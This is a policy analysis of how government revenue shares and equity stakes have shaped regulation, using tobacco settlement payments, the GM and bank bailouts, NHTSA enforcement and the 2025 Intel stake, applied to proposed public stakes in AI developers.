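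Private financial ties also make the case harder to interpret. Taylor notes that Trump owned at least $13 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025 and that Nvidia added $20 million to its donation for the new White House ballroom about five weeks before the H200 approval. Nvidia calls the gift charitable, and Huang swore that it was unrelated to the approval. If these ties did influence the approval, the case would show a personal conflict of interest rather than the effect of a public claim.

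Trade talks with China and the wish to keep Chinese developers on American chips explain most of the policy. The public revenue was tiny beside the federal budget and was probably not the deciding factor. The charge made the decision easier to defend, because Trump could announce that the country was getting paid, but it did not win over Congress. One week after the tariff took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict the exports, against the White House's wishes (Roll Call (2026)).

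### A payment for every cigarette

In November 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the four largest cigarette makers (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) accepted limits on advertising and agreed to pay the states every year, with no end date. The payments were estimated to total $206 billion over the first 25 years. The other four states had already settled separately.

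The yearly payment starts from a base amount, $9 billion since 2018. It rises with inflation, by at least 3% a year, and falls with sales:

payment = base × inflation factor × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − V/V₀)]

V is the number of cigarettes the original signatories ship in a year, and V₀ is the 1997 figure, about 476 billion. In 2022 the major manufacturers sold about 174 billion cigarettes, 64% fewer. The formula cuts the payment by about 62%, from $9 billion to $3.4 billion, but more than twenty years of inflation adjustments raise it to about $7 billion.

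The states therefore receive about 37 cents per pack of 20 before adjusting for inflation and roughly 75 cents after. They also have a smaller stake in the companies' profits. When sales fall but the original signatories' operating income from American cigarettes rises above about $7.2 billion, adjusted for inflation, the states recover part of the lost payment, equal to a quarter of the excess.

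The tobacco companies passed the cost on to smokers, raising the wholesale price by 45 cents a pack on the day of the settlement. Frank Sloan, Carrie Mathews and Justin Trogdon concluded in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (2004) that the settlement did the companies no major harm and that some of its features seem to have increased their profits.

### Charging the rivals too

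Higher prices gave companies outside the settlement a chance to undercut the signatories. The agreement therefore gave each state a strong reason to pass an escrow law, which required a manufacturer to join the settlement or deposit money for every cigarette it sold in the state. From 2007 the deposit was about 1.9 cents a cigarette before adjusting for inflation, or 38 cents a pack, almost the same as the signatories' cost.

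The manufacturer owns the deposit and earns the interest. If the state wins damages against the manufacturer, the deposit is used to pay them. Otherwise the manufacturer gets the deposit back after 25 years. The official reason was that a small company could sell cheap cigarettes for a few years, pay out its profits and have nothing left when sick smokers or the state sued. This is a real danger with any hazardous product, but it does not explain why the deposit had to match the incumbents' payments.

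The settlement penalises states that let manufacturers outside it gain market share. If the signatories' combined share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, and an economic consulting firm finds that the settlement was a significant cause, their payments can fall by 3% for each further point. A loss of seven points could therefore cut payments by 15%. A state that diligently enforces its escrow law is exempt, and its portion of the cut shifts to the states that did not, which can lose up to their whole payment for the year. The signatories claimed a reduction of about $1.1 billion for 2003. In 2013 arbitrators found that six states, including Pennsylvania and Missouri, had not diligently enforced their laws in 2003.

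The original escrow law helped entrants by refunding any deposit that exceeded the state's share of what the manufacturer would have paid as a signatory. A company selling only in a state with a 2% share could recover about 98% of its deposit. Nearly every state later repealed this refund, which raised costs for small regional brands.

Even companies that joined did not all get the same terms. Small manufacturers that signed within about three months pay only on sales above their 1998 market share, or above 125% of their 1997 share if that is higher, while a company founded in 2005 pays on every cigarette. In *Freedom Holdings*, importers argued that New York's laws created an illegal cartel. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2004 but ruled for the state in 2010. Courts have generally upheld the escrow laws, which protect incumbents' profits.

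### The Illinois appeal bond

On March 21, 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and awarded $3 billion of that to the state as punitive damages. To stop the winner from collecting during an appeal, a defendant normally posts a bond, a guarantee that it can pay if it loses. The judge set Philip Morris's bond at $12 billion.

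Philip Morris warned that it could not raise this amount, might file for bankruptcy and might miss the $2.6 billion it owed the states on April 15. More than 30 state attorneys general, the officials who had sued the industry in the 1990s, then asked the court to reduce the bond. On April 14 the judge cut it to $6.8 billion, made up of $800 million in cash and a $6 billion note that Philip Morris already held from its parent company. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned the whole judgment in 2005.

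The reversal suggests that the states' argument had merit. A defendant that cannot afford the bond may lose its right to appeal. But the attorneys general intervened because their states' budgets depended on the payment, and some states had sold bonds backed by future settlement money. State officials did not show similar urgency in helping other defendants facing large appeal bonds.

Legislatures went further and limited the bonds that defendants must post to appeal. Florida, which had its own tobacco settlement, capped the bond for punitive damages at $100 million in 2000, two months before a jury awarded smokers $145 billion. California passed a $150 million cap in 2003 that applied only to companies in the settlement. Altria, the parent of Philip Morris, now reports that 47 states limit appeal bonds or do not require them. Many of these laws cover all defendants and came out of a wider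 campaign to limit lawsuits, so the settlement does not explain all 47.

### Why the rules still tightened

Smoking kept falling while the states received the money. About 24% of American adults smoked in 1998 and about 11% in 2023. The average state cigarette tax rose from around 40 cents a pack to nearly $2, and most states banned smoking in restaurants or bars. California, which had protected the signatories from large appeal bonds, raised its own tax by $2 a pack in 2017.

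The way the settlement divides its payments helps explain this. Each state receives a fixed percentage of a national total, so it loses little when its own residents smoke less. Suppose a state with a 2% share adds $1 to a tax of $1.50 a pack, and sales there fall from 500 million packs to 450 million. The state gains $450 million from the increase and loses $75 million in revenue from the old tax. At 75 cents a pack, national settlement payments fall by $37.5 million, but the state loses only $750,000 of that and the other states lose the rest.

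The bankruptcy of Philip Morris would have cost every state money at once. The states' claim gave them a strong reason to keep the company solvent but little reason to protect cigarette sales within their own borders. This explains how the same governments could tax cigarettes heavily and also help the largest seller in court.

The revenue share may still have had an effect even though taxes rose, because states might have raised them faster if they had received fixed sums. Every state has a settlement, so there is no group without one to compare. Public opinion had also turned against smoking, and the settlement itself reduced smoking by raising prices.

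### Rates set by rule and rates set by bargain

An AI revenue share modelled on the tobacco settlement would probably leave safety rules less open to bargaining than one modelled on the chip charge. A cigarette maker pays according to a public formula and cannot negotiate a lower rate with a state official who is about to ban smoking in bars. In the chip case, the president both controlled the export permit and negotiated the price, so a company could offer money while asking for permission.

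Like any tax on sales, the chip charge is easiest to bear for companies with high margins, such as Nvidia. Bargaining also favors incumbents, because a newcomer is less likely to get a meeting with the president. Tobacco's escrow laws similarly protected incumbents, but entrants could at least read those laws in advance and challenge them in court.

The same problem would arise with permits to release AI models. Suppose a model fails a safety test, but releasing it anyway would bring its developer $10 billion in sales and $4 billion in profit. If the developer must repair the model before release, the regulator's decision depends on the test. If the government can sell an exception, the developer could offer up to $4 billion, or 40% of sales, even if the release would do ten times that much damage to the public. A smaller developer with an equally risky model and $100 million in sales could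 offer far less, so the government would have much less financial reason to exempt it.

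## Government shares in rescued companies

Unlike a royalty, shares can give a government power over a company as well as money. Between 2008 and 2013 the United States held most of the carmaker General Motors (GM) and the insurer AIG, and for a time a third of the bank Citigroup, while its agencies continued to regulate all three. Of the proposals for AI companies, only the Sanders bill, which would take half the stock, comes close to stakes of this size. If ownership distorts regulation, the effect should be easier to see in these rescued companies than in one where the state holds 5%.

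### How the Treasury became an owner

The government acquired shares in companies as a by-product of lending to them during the financial crisis. It took the shares as a condition of the loan or because the borrower could not carry more debt. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion and demanded a 79.9% stake, which a trust held at first. By the end of that year, Citigroup had received $45 billion from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund that Congress had created to stabilise the banks. In return the Treasury got preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and usually carries no vote. In 2009 it exchanged $25 billion of this stock for ordinary shares, which made the bank look safer because ordinary shares absorb losses first.

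General Motors (GM) lost almost $40 billion in 2007 and $31 billion in 2008, according to Goolsbee and Krueger (2015), in *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler*. Both economists advised President Obama on the rescue. Congress failed to agree on help in December 2008, so the Bush administration lent GM and its smaller rival Chrysler money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Obama's team then rejected both companies' recovery plans as unrealistic. GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, and on July 10 it sold its useful assets to a new company, also called General Motors. The old shareholders lost their whole investment. The Treasury gave up most of its loans and received 61% of the new shares, along with $8.8 billion in debt and preferred stock. The other owners were a health-care trust for retired car workers, the Canadian government and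 the old company's bondholders.

| Company | Treasury's largest share of the ordinary stock | Last shares sold | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 61% | December 2013 | Put in $51.0 billion, got back $39.7 billion |
| Chrysler | About 10% | July 2011 | Put in $12.5 billion, got back $11.2 billion |
| Citigroup | 34% | December 2010 | Sold $25 billion of shares for $31.85 billion |
| AIG | 92% | December 2012 | Gained about $23 billion on up to $182 billion of support, including the Federal Reserve's |

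The Treasury lost $11.3 billion on GM. Goolsbee and Krueger still defend the rescue, arguing that a collapse of GM and Chrysler would have cost at least 500,000 jobs at once. A government that accepts such a loss to save jobs is not behaving like an investor. This makes its later decisions harder to interpret, because a favour to GM could have been meant to protect either jobs or the government's shares.

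### A reluctant shareholder

Obama called the government a reluctant shareholder and promised to "take a hands-off approach and get out quickly". His economic adviser Larry Summers turned this into rules under which the Treasury would help choose the board at the start, vote only on major matters such as mergers, leave the managers to run the company, and sell its shares as soon as practicable.

Goolsbee and Krueger think the administration mostly kept to these rules, but they list exceptions. The administration stopped GM from moving its headquarters from central Detroit to the suburb of Warren, although the move made some business sense. It made the companies promise not to shift work from American plants abroad. Together with Congress, it limited executives' pay.

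Members of Congress had made no promise to stay out of GM's decisions. KPBS (2009) reported that they lobbied GM and the White House over which dealers to close and where to build a new car. GM planned to close a parts warehouse in the Massachusetts district of Barney Frank, chair of the House committee that oversees banks, but kept it open for another 14 months after he intervened. LAist reported that when Frank was asked about meddling, he replied that there would be no General Motors without it.

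The largest fight was over car dealers. GM wanted to drop more than 1,000 dealers because it had too many for its sales. Senator John Rockefeller of West Virginia called the heads of GM and Chrysler to a hearing in June 2009 and invited a dealer from his state to testify beside them. A GM executive later phoned the dealer and said the company would save his business, according to a press report quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Government Motors Revealed* (2009). In December Congress gave every rejected dealer a right to arbitration, and in March 2010 GM offered to take back 661 of them.

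These interventions worked against the state's financial interest. GM's managers believed that the company would be worth more with fewer dealers, and the Treasury owned 61% of it. But a dealer's employees, customers and friends were concentrated in one congressional district, while the public's gain from a higher share price would be spread across the whole country. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Government as Dominant Shareholder* (2011) records a December 2009 hearing at which the two parties disagreed about what the shares were for. Dennis Kucinich, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, complained that the rescue had sped up job losses and plant closures. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, wanted taxpayers repaid quickly and thought that political demands were making this harder.

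Ownership also made pressure easier to hide, because a shareholder, unlike a regulator, can just telephone the company. Kahan and Rock (2010), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, pointed out that a helpful suggestion from a Treasury official at a cocktail party carries a different weight when the government controls 30% to 80% of the company.

Kahan and Rock were mainly concerned with the other shareholders. If a private investor controls both a carmaker and a car lender, and makes the lender give cheap loans to the carmaker's customers, the lender's other shareholders can sue, and the investor may have to prove that the deal was fair. In 2009 the Treasury owned 60% of GM and 56% of GMAC, the lender that financed GM's sales. Had it moved $100 million from GMAC to GM, it would have lost $56 million on one holding and gained $60 million on the other. GMAC's other owners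 would have lost $44 million, and Ford would have faced a subsidised rival. But people can sue the federal government only where it has consented, so a lawsuit would have been much harder to win. In a longer article, Kahan and Rock (2011) concluded that federal law had displaced the usual protections without really replacing them, and that the government should either build new ones or sell quickly.

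### GM, Toyota and the car safety regulator

In April 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collected a $16.4 million penalty from Toyota, the largest the law then allowed, for being slow to report sticking accelerator pedals. The federal government, which NHTSA is part of, owned 61% of General Motors (GM), one of Toyota's main competitors. Earlier that year GM had offered Toyota owners special deals to switch. In 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares, GM admitted to a deadly defect in its own cars.

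| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2007 | NHTSA declines to investigate airbag failures in small GM cars |
| July 2009 | The Treasury takes 61% of GM |
| April 2010 | Toyota pays $16.4 million for late reporting |
| 2010 | NHTSA looks at the GM airbag failures again and sees no trend |
| December 2010 | Toyota pays another $32.4 million |
| December 2012 | Toyota pays another $17.4 million |
| December 9, 2013 | The Treasury sells its last GM shares |
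| February 10, 2014 | GM begins its recall for faulty ignition switches |
| March 2014 | Toyota pays $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case |
| May 2014 | GM pays $35 million for late reporting |
| September 2015 | GM pays $900 million to settle a criminal case |

The GM ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut engine power and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. The Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* (2014) counted 2.2 million recalled vehicles by the end of March. A compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

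Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* reported that Peter Flaherty, who ran a conservative watchdog group, had asked a House committee to examine whether public ownership influenced the failure to deal with the cars. Attorney General Eric Holder, asked the same question at a news conference, said he was not sure that it had.

The dates do not support the simplest version of the charge. GM knew of a problem with some of its switches in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the deaths that GM had linked to the switch when it announced the recall all happened in 2009 or earlier. In 2007, when the government owned no GM shares and had no plan to buy any, NHTSA staff proposed an investigation of the airbag failures and a review panel turned it down. The review in 2010 reached the same result. If ownership had changed the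 agency's attitude, the two decisions would probably have differed.

NHTSA had not been tough on Toyota before the rescue either. *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* (Steinzor 2015) traces complaints of Toyotas accelerating by themselves back to 2000. In more than six years of reviews, the agency never used its power to demand Toyota's records, although officials believed the company was withholding information. Toyota recalled millions of cars only in January 2010, after an August 2009 crash in California killed four people and made the problem notorious. Only two of the agency's 125 engineers specialised in electronics. Steinzor blames the agency's weak powers, small budget and habit of negotiating, which would explain why it was slow to act against both companies.

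Two facts suggest that government ownership may have softened NHTSA's treatment of GM. The agency fined BMW, Ford and Toyota while the Treasury held GM shares, but fined GM only after the Treasury had sold them. It was also slow to disclose a fire in GM's new plug-in car, the Chevrolet Volt. The battery of a Volt caught fire in a car park three weeks after NHTSA crash-tested the car in May 2011. NHTSA made this public in November, after journalists had found out, and then opened a formal investigation. House Republicans accused the agency of protecting the government's investment. NHTSA's head, David Strickland, said that engineers had needed the time to find the cause. The agency closed the case in January 2012 without finding a defect. The five-month delay helped GM, but no Volt had caught fire after an ordinary road crash, and NHTSA could have protected the company further by not opening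 an investigation.

The government had only a modest financial motive to avoid a recall. Suppose that recalling 2.2 million cars costs $100 each, or $220 million. GM was paying almost no profit tax, so the state would lose money mainly through its 61% stake. That loss would be about $134 million, or 0.4% of the $33 billion the stake was worth in late 2010. Bad publicity could have cost more, especially in the months before November 2010, when the Treasury sold its first large block of shares. Fines also had less purpose, because the state would have borne part of them as a shareholder. If GM had paid a $35 million fine while the Treasury owned 61% of it, the state would have collected $35 million and lost $21 million on its shares.

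A statistical test could compare how often NHTSA opened investigations of GM and of other carmakers, for similar numbers of complaints, before, during and after public ownership, but it would detect only a large change. The agency opened about 100 investigations a year. If a fifth normally concerned GM, the company would have faced about 88 in the four years and five months that the Treasury held shares, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by nine or so. The test therefore could not distinguish a regulator that was 10% more lenient from a neutral one. The agency's records would not help much either. Government auditors found in 2011 that it did not document why its review panel accepted some cases and rejected others.

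The government tightened fuel economy standards for new cars in 2010 and 2012, while it held shares in GM. The standards could have been especially hard on GM, which had the smallest share of the small-car market among the major carmakers, although the targets were easier for larger vehicles. GM endorsed the 2012 standards before they became final. It owed its survival to the government and could hardly have refused, but Toyota and Honda endorsed them too.

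### The tax losses

Ownership affected GM's taxes much more clearly. To stop profitable companies from buying failed ones just to deduct their past losses, Congress limited such deductions in 1986. Under section 382 of the tax code, if more than 50 percentage points of a company's ownership change hands within three years, it can deduct its past losses each year only up to its value multiplied by an interest rate that the government publishes.

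GM had $45 billion of past losses, according to *Can the Treasury Exempt Its Own Companies from Tax?* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2011), enough for a company earning $9 billion a year to pay no tax for five years. The Treasury's plan to sell its 61% stake threatened to trigger a limit on how much of those losses GM could deduct each year. For a company worth $54 billion, at an interest rate of 4%, the limit would be about $2.2 billion a year, and the losses would expire before it had used them all. Investors would then have paid less for the shares.

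The Treasury solved the problem by issuing a series of notices, from 2008 on, that created an exception for shares the government owns. The statute contains no such exception. One notice, in January 2010, provided that the Treasury's own sales of rescue shares would not count as a change of ownership. Similar notices protected AIG and Citigroup, which had $46.1 billion of tax assets on its books. Tax assets also counted, within limits, towards the capital that bank regulators require as a cushion against losses, so the notices made it easier for Citigroup to meet that requirement.

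Ramseyer and Rasmusen use a working figure of $12 billion for what GM's losses were worth to its shareholders. On that figure, the Treasury gave up $12 billion in future tax and got back 61%, or $7.3 billion, through a higher share price. The other $4.7 billion went to the retirees' trust, Canada and the bondholders. The public lost money on the exchange, but the rescue looked $7.3 billion cheaper because GM's share price was far more visible than its future tax bills. A government that cared about all its receipts equally would have had no financial reason to do this.

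Emily McMahon, then the Treasury's senior tax official, defended the notices in *Just the Facts*. She argued that Congress wanted to stop companies from trading in tax losses, whereas the government pays no tax and had not bought GM for its deductions. She also argued that stronger companies would attract private investors sooner. Benmelech (2011), in *Can the Treasury Exempt its Own Companies from Tax?*, added that GM might not have survived bankruptcy without the losses. If it had failed, a federal insurer would have taken on much of its pension debt, and more of its retirees would have relied on public health care.

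McMahon is right about the purpose of the 1986 law, but that is a reason for Congress to change the law, and Congress had not done so. Ramseyer and Rasmusen point out that no one could challenge the notices in court, because nobody has the right to sue over another taxpayer's tax break. They propose giving members of Congress that right. Benmelech's argument is stronger for the summer of 2009 than for January 2010, when the new GM was already out of bankruptcy.

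In an earlier notice, issued in September 2008 before TARP existed, the Treasury relaxed the same section of the tax code for banks that bought other banks. This helped Wells Fargo buy its rival Wachovia, and observers put the possible cost at more than $100 billion before Congress ended it. The Treasury owned neither bank, which shows that it would grant such relief in a panic without holding shares. But the 2010 notice applied only to companies in which the Treasury held shares, and it directly raised the price at which the Treasury could sell them, so it is the favour to GM that is hardest to explain without the stake.

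### Rivals of the rescued companies

A witness from the Cato Institute told Congress in 2011 that the rescue had denied Ford, Honda and Hyundai the customers they would have won from a failing GM. Some economists expected the government to favour the rescued companies openly. In WardsAuto's *Analyst Predicts U.S. Policy Makers Will Favor GM, Chrysler* (2009), Sean McAlinden of the Center for Automotive Research forecast that the government would create "national champions" because it had a vested interest in them.

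The rescue protected GM, and the tax notices gave it an advantage, but the forecast was otherwise wrong. In the summer of 2009, weeks after the Treasury took its shares, the government paid Americans up to $4,500 to trade in old cars for more efficient ones. The scheme covered every carmaker, and Toyota sold more cars under it than GM did. GM's share of the American market fell from 19.6% in 2009 to 17.6% in 2012.

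The rescue of Chrysler is further evidence that the government did not act like an investor in GM, who would have let Chrysler fail. About three-quarters of Chrysler's sales were in types of vehicle, such as pickups and minivans, where GM and Ford made two-thirds of the remaining sales. Goolsbee and Krueger advised against saving Chrysler, partly because GM would have recovered faster without it. Obama saved it anyway, while his team was preparing to take a majority stake in GM. Ford had publicly supported the rescue of its rivals because they shared many suppliers, which might have gone bankrupt with them.

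Britain went further in the bank rescue that created Lloyds Banking Group. In September 2008 Lloyds TSB agreed to buy HBOS, the country's largest mortgage lender, which was running out of money. The merged bank would hold nearly a third of personal current accounts. On October 24 the Office of Fair Trading, which reviewed mergers, advised that the deal could substantially reduce competition in current accounts, mortgages and small-business banking, and should be fully investigated. A new order that day allowed ministers to weigh financial stability against competition. A week later the Business Secretary, Peter Mandelson, approved the merger without an investigation.

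Ministers announced that they would set the competition rules aside when the banks agreed the deal in September, to stop HBOS from collapsing. The government said it would buy shares in the banks about a month later. Although the state ended up with about 43% of the merged bank, this timing counts against reading the case as an owner protecting its company from competition law. By late October, though, public money was on its way to both banks, and the Office of Fair Trading reasoned that HBOS could survive with that support and without the merger. Mandelson could therefore have reconsidered, at a time when the state was about to own much of the merged bank.

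The European Commission, which polices state aid in the EU and owned no shares in Lloyds, acted to correct the loss of competition caused by the merger. In November 2009 it approved the rescue on condition that Lloyds sell more than 600 branches. Those branches opened as the bank TSB in 2013, five years after the merger.

### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

A handful of rescued companies is too small a sample to show how regulators usually treat government-owned organizations. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same federal rules. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

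Public facilities may break the rules more often than private ones because they have a harder time raising money to comply. A private company can usually pay for a new filter by raising its prices, while the manager of a city power plant has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. Regulators may also be more lenient with public offenders. A fine on a city takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and a regulator can't realistically shut down a town's only water supply. Public bodies also have allies in legislatures. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court for trying to build a dam in breach of the Endangered Species Act, Congress gave it an exemption.

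The analysis allowed for each facility's size or type, its earlier record, the year, the state, and local poverty and unemployment.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water violations that threaten health | 14% more | Yes |
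| Failures to test or report water quality | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

These percentages are relative, so they make the differences seem larger than they are. In a typical year, about 11 of every 100 plants and hospitals were breaking a clean-air rule, and public ownership added roughly one more. Regulators sanctioned public offenders nearly as often as private ones, but were about five percentage points less likely to fine them.

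Public and private facilities may also differ in ways the data do not capture. Cities often run facilities that no company wants, such as a hospital in a poor district. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the comparison to every large source of air pollution, public ones still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Konisky warned against reading the results as a simple case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*.

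The results concern full government ownership, so we can learn little from them about a government that owns 5% of an AI company. That company would still raise its own money and face competition, and it could pass on the cost of a safety test through its prices, so the reasons that publicly owned plants break more rules would mostly not apply to it.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the lenient fines to political cost and sympathy among public servants. Fiscal exposure also does not explain them, because local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants while state and federal agencies enforced the rules, so officials who spared a city plant a fine were protecting another government's budget. This suggests that the number of shares matters less than whether officials come to see a company as part of the government. A federal stake in an AI developer would put the owner and the regulator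 in the same government, so even a small holding could foster that sympathy.

### Where ownership mattered most

Of the three choices, the evidence is strongest on how far the state protects incumbents. The Treasury wrote the tax notices, which were worth billions, for companies in which it held shares. The British government set aside a merger review for a bank in which it was about to take a large stake. Even here, much of the protection was meant to prevent a collapse and began before the state held any shares, so public ownership explains less of it than the headlines suggested.

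Critics' best evidence on safety is the five months of silence about the Volt and the lack of fines for GM. But the regulator had failed in the same way with Toyota, and had ignored the problem with GM's ignition switches before the rescue. Konisky and Teodoro offer stronger evidence of leniency, but it comes from facilities that governments own outright.

The cases provide almost no evidence of how government shares affect the speed of deployment. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no permit to launch a model, so the government had no approval to speed up. The GM case therefore cannot show how an AI regulator that had to approve each release would use that power.

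The tax problem, however, could return with AI almost unchanged. Some developers are piling up losses, and the Sanders bill would give the government half the stock of the largest ones. Section 382 limits the use of past losses once ownership has shifted by more than 50 percentage points, so selling a few more shares to new investors soon after the transfer could trigger the limit. That would reduce the value of the government's own half, giving it the same reason as in 2010 to write an exception. Young companies often run into the limit when they sell shares to investors, and an exception for state-owned shares would not help them. An entrant could pay tax on its first profits while an incumbent half owned by the public paid none.

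## Government stakes in chip makers and AI companies

The US Treasury took shares in GM and AIG to prevent their collapse and sold them within a few years. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel, a chipmaker that was struggling but not bankrupt, and it has set no date for selling its stake. The Intel stake is the closest thing to a precedent for the stakes in AI developers that OpenAI, Senator Sanders and Trump administration officials have discussed.

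### The Intel deal

Intel designs processors and runs a foundry, which makes chips designed by other companies. In early August 2025 Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met him at the White House on August 11, and on August 22 Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department shares in return for $8.9 billion of public money. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Intel had already won this money as grants. Most of it came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets out the terms.

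| Part of the deal | Terms |
|---|---|
| Shares issued at the start | 274.6 million at $20.74, for $5.7 billion of faster grant payments |
| Shares held back | 158.7 million at $20.00, which the government receives as it pays Intel $3.2 billion to make chips for the military |
| Warrants (rights to buy more shares) | 240.5 million at $20.00, usable only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51% within five years |
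| Votes | The government must vote with Intel's board, with a few exceptions |
| Sale | Not in the first year, and after that only in offerings spread among many buyers |

The government can vote its Intel shares freely only on proposals that would breach the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. The stake therefore gives the government money but almost no formal power, so the Intel case cannot test the expectation that owning shares makes a government regulate strictly.

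The warrants give the government more influence than its votes do. If Intel had sold most of its foundry in early November 2026, the government could have bought shares worth about $55 for $20 each, gaining more than $8 billion at the other shareholders' expense. The higher Intel's share price, the more it costs the company to give up its factories.

In exchange for the shares, the Commerce Department released Intel from most of the obligations attached to its main grant. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, it also gave up its rights to reclaim money or share profits under $2.2 billion of earlier payments. Lawfare points out that the government received equity when it could have had a guarantee of new factories. Under the grant, the government would have had reason to demand money back if Intel cancelled a factory. As a shareholder,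 it stands to gain from the cancellation if investors think the factory would lose money.

Intel agreed to the deal reluctantly. David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to company notes that Stan describes. Board minutes show that the directors found the proposed terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later. In March 2026, Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the board and the Commerce Department with a *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, a suit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. He alleges that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won the immediate release of the grants. A federal judge in Delaware will hear the case on December 10, 2026.

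### What the government has done for Intel since

The government has helped Intel most by finding it customers. In the summer of 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Washington to argue against a planned 100% tariff on imported chips. Apple won an exemption by promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars more in the United States. In the same talks, Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed Cook to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. This account comes from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, as summarised by Long Yue of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Hess (2026), in *Trump admin reportedly urged Apple to procure chips from Intel*, saw the episode as a sign of how powerful Intel's government backing is. Trump announced on June 18, 2026, that Apple would work with Intel, as Mion (2026) reported in *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design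 and production*. TSMC, Apple's main supplier in Taiwan, loses any orders that Apple moves to Intel.

But the pressure on Apple began before the government owned any shares. Trump's stated reason was that the country needed to design and make its own chips. Intel's foundry also lost $10.4 billion over four quarters, so it needed customers whoever owned it. The stake and the search for customers therefore both seem to come from the same policy. Trump's boasts about the profit on the shares may still make that policy harder to drop.

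The government's shares in Intel came without special rights to information, but Tan visits Commerce officials about once a month, according to Long, and Intel's finance chief briefs the official in charge of the chip programme every quarter. If a safety regulator had this kind of access to an AI developer, it could hear about a risky launch months in advance. But the officials Intel briefs are also trying to make its foundry succeed.

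In August 2026 Intel's Lip-Bu Tan wanted to sell at least $15 billion of new stock, partly to finish a delayed factory in Ohio, and phoned Lutnick before announcing it. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that Lutnick approved, although the sale would dilute the government's 9.9% stake. The shares fell 4% on the news, a paper loss of roughly $1.7 billion on a government holding then worth about $42 billion. The episode is evidence against the idea that officials always protect the share price, but it does not prove that Lutnick put chipmaking ahead of the price, because he may have expected the factory to make up the loss.

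The stake could also harm Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States and warned investors that other governments might treat it as a subsidised firm. The stake also poses a legal risk at home. The US patent office lets companies challenge rivals' patents without a full trial, but its director has barred a challenge on the ground that a foreign government controlled the company bringing it. In Bloomberg Government's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy*, lawyers discuss whether Intel's opponents could use the same argument. The director has written that the size of a government's stake does not necessarily decide the matter.

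The government can influence a chip maker without owning shares in it. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive in November 2026 after Trump administration officials spent a weekend working on his return and offered the company assurances. Nvidia had given the government no stock. Officials cared about the company because of its importance to the economy, so the government's stake in Intel may explain less of their interest in Intel than it seems to.

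### Legal authority and other technology stakes

Congress has not clearly authorised most of these purchases. The CHIPS Act allows "financial assistance" to chipmakers and neither permits nor forbids taking equity in return. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department can defend the Intel deal by pointing to that silence and to its broad power to write contracts. The history is less helpful to the department, because in 2022 the Senate did not adopt an amendment from Senators Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have made grant recipients hand over equity. The Biden administration instead asked recipients of the largest grants for a share of any profits above forecast.

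The Defense Department appears to have relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for expanding industries that the military needs, to take its stake in the rare-earth mining company MP Materials. Of the agencies involved, only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to invest abroad, has clear authority to buy equity. A 1945 law also requires Congress's specific approval before an agency acquires a corporation "to act as an agency". This requirement probably doesn't apply to a minority holding such as the government's stake in Intel, but it might apply to a 50% stake in an AI developer.

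Companies that agree to such deals have little reason to sue. Paisner had a reason because he is a shareholder and the deal diluted his holding. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, welcomed his suit and urged Congress to define when the government may take equity and to outlaw conflicts of interest. She is a former Pentagon official who supports public stakes in industries the military depends on, so her objection is to the lack of rules.

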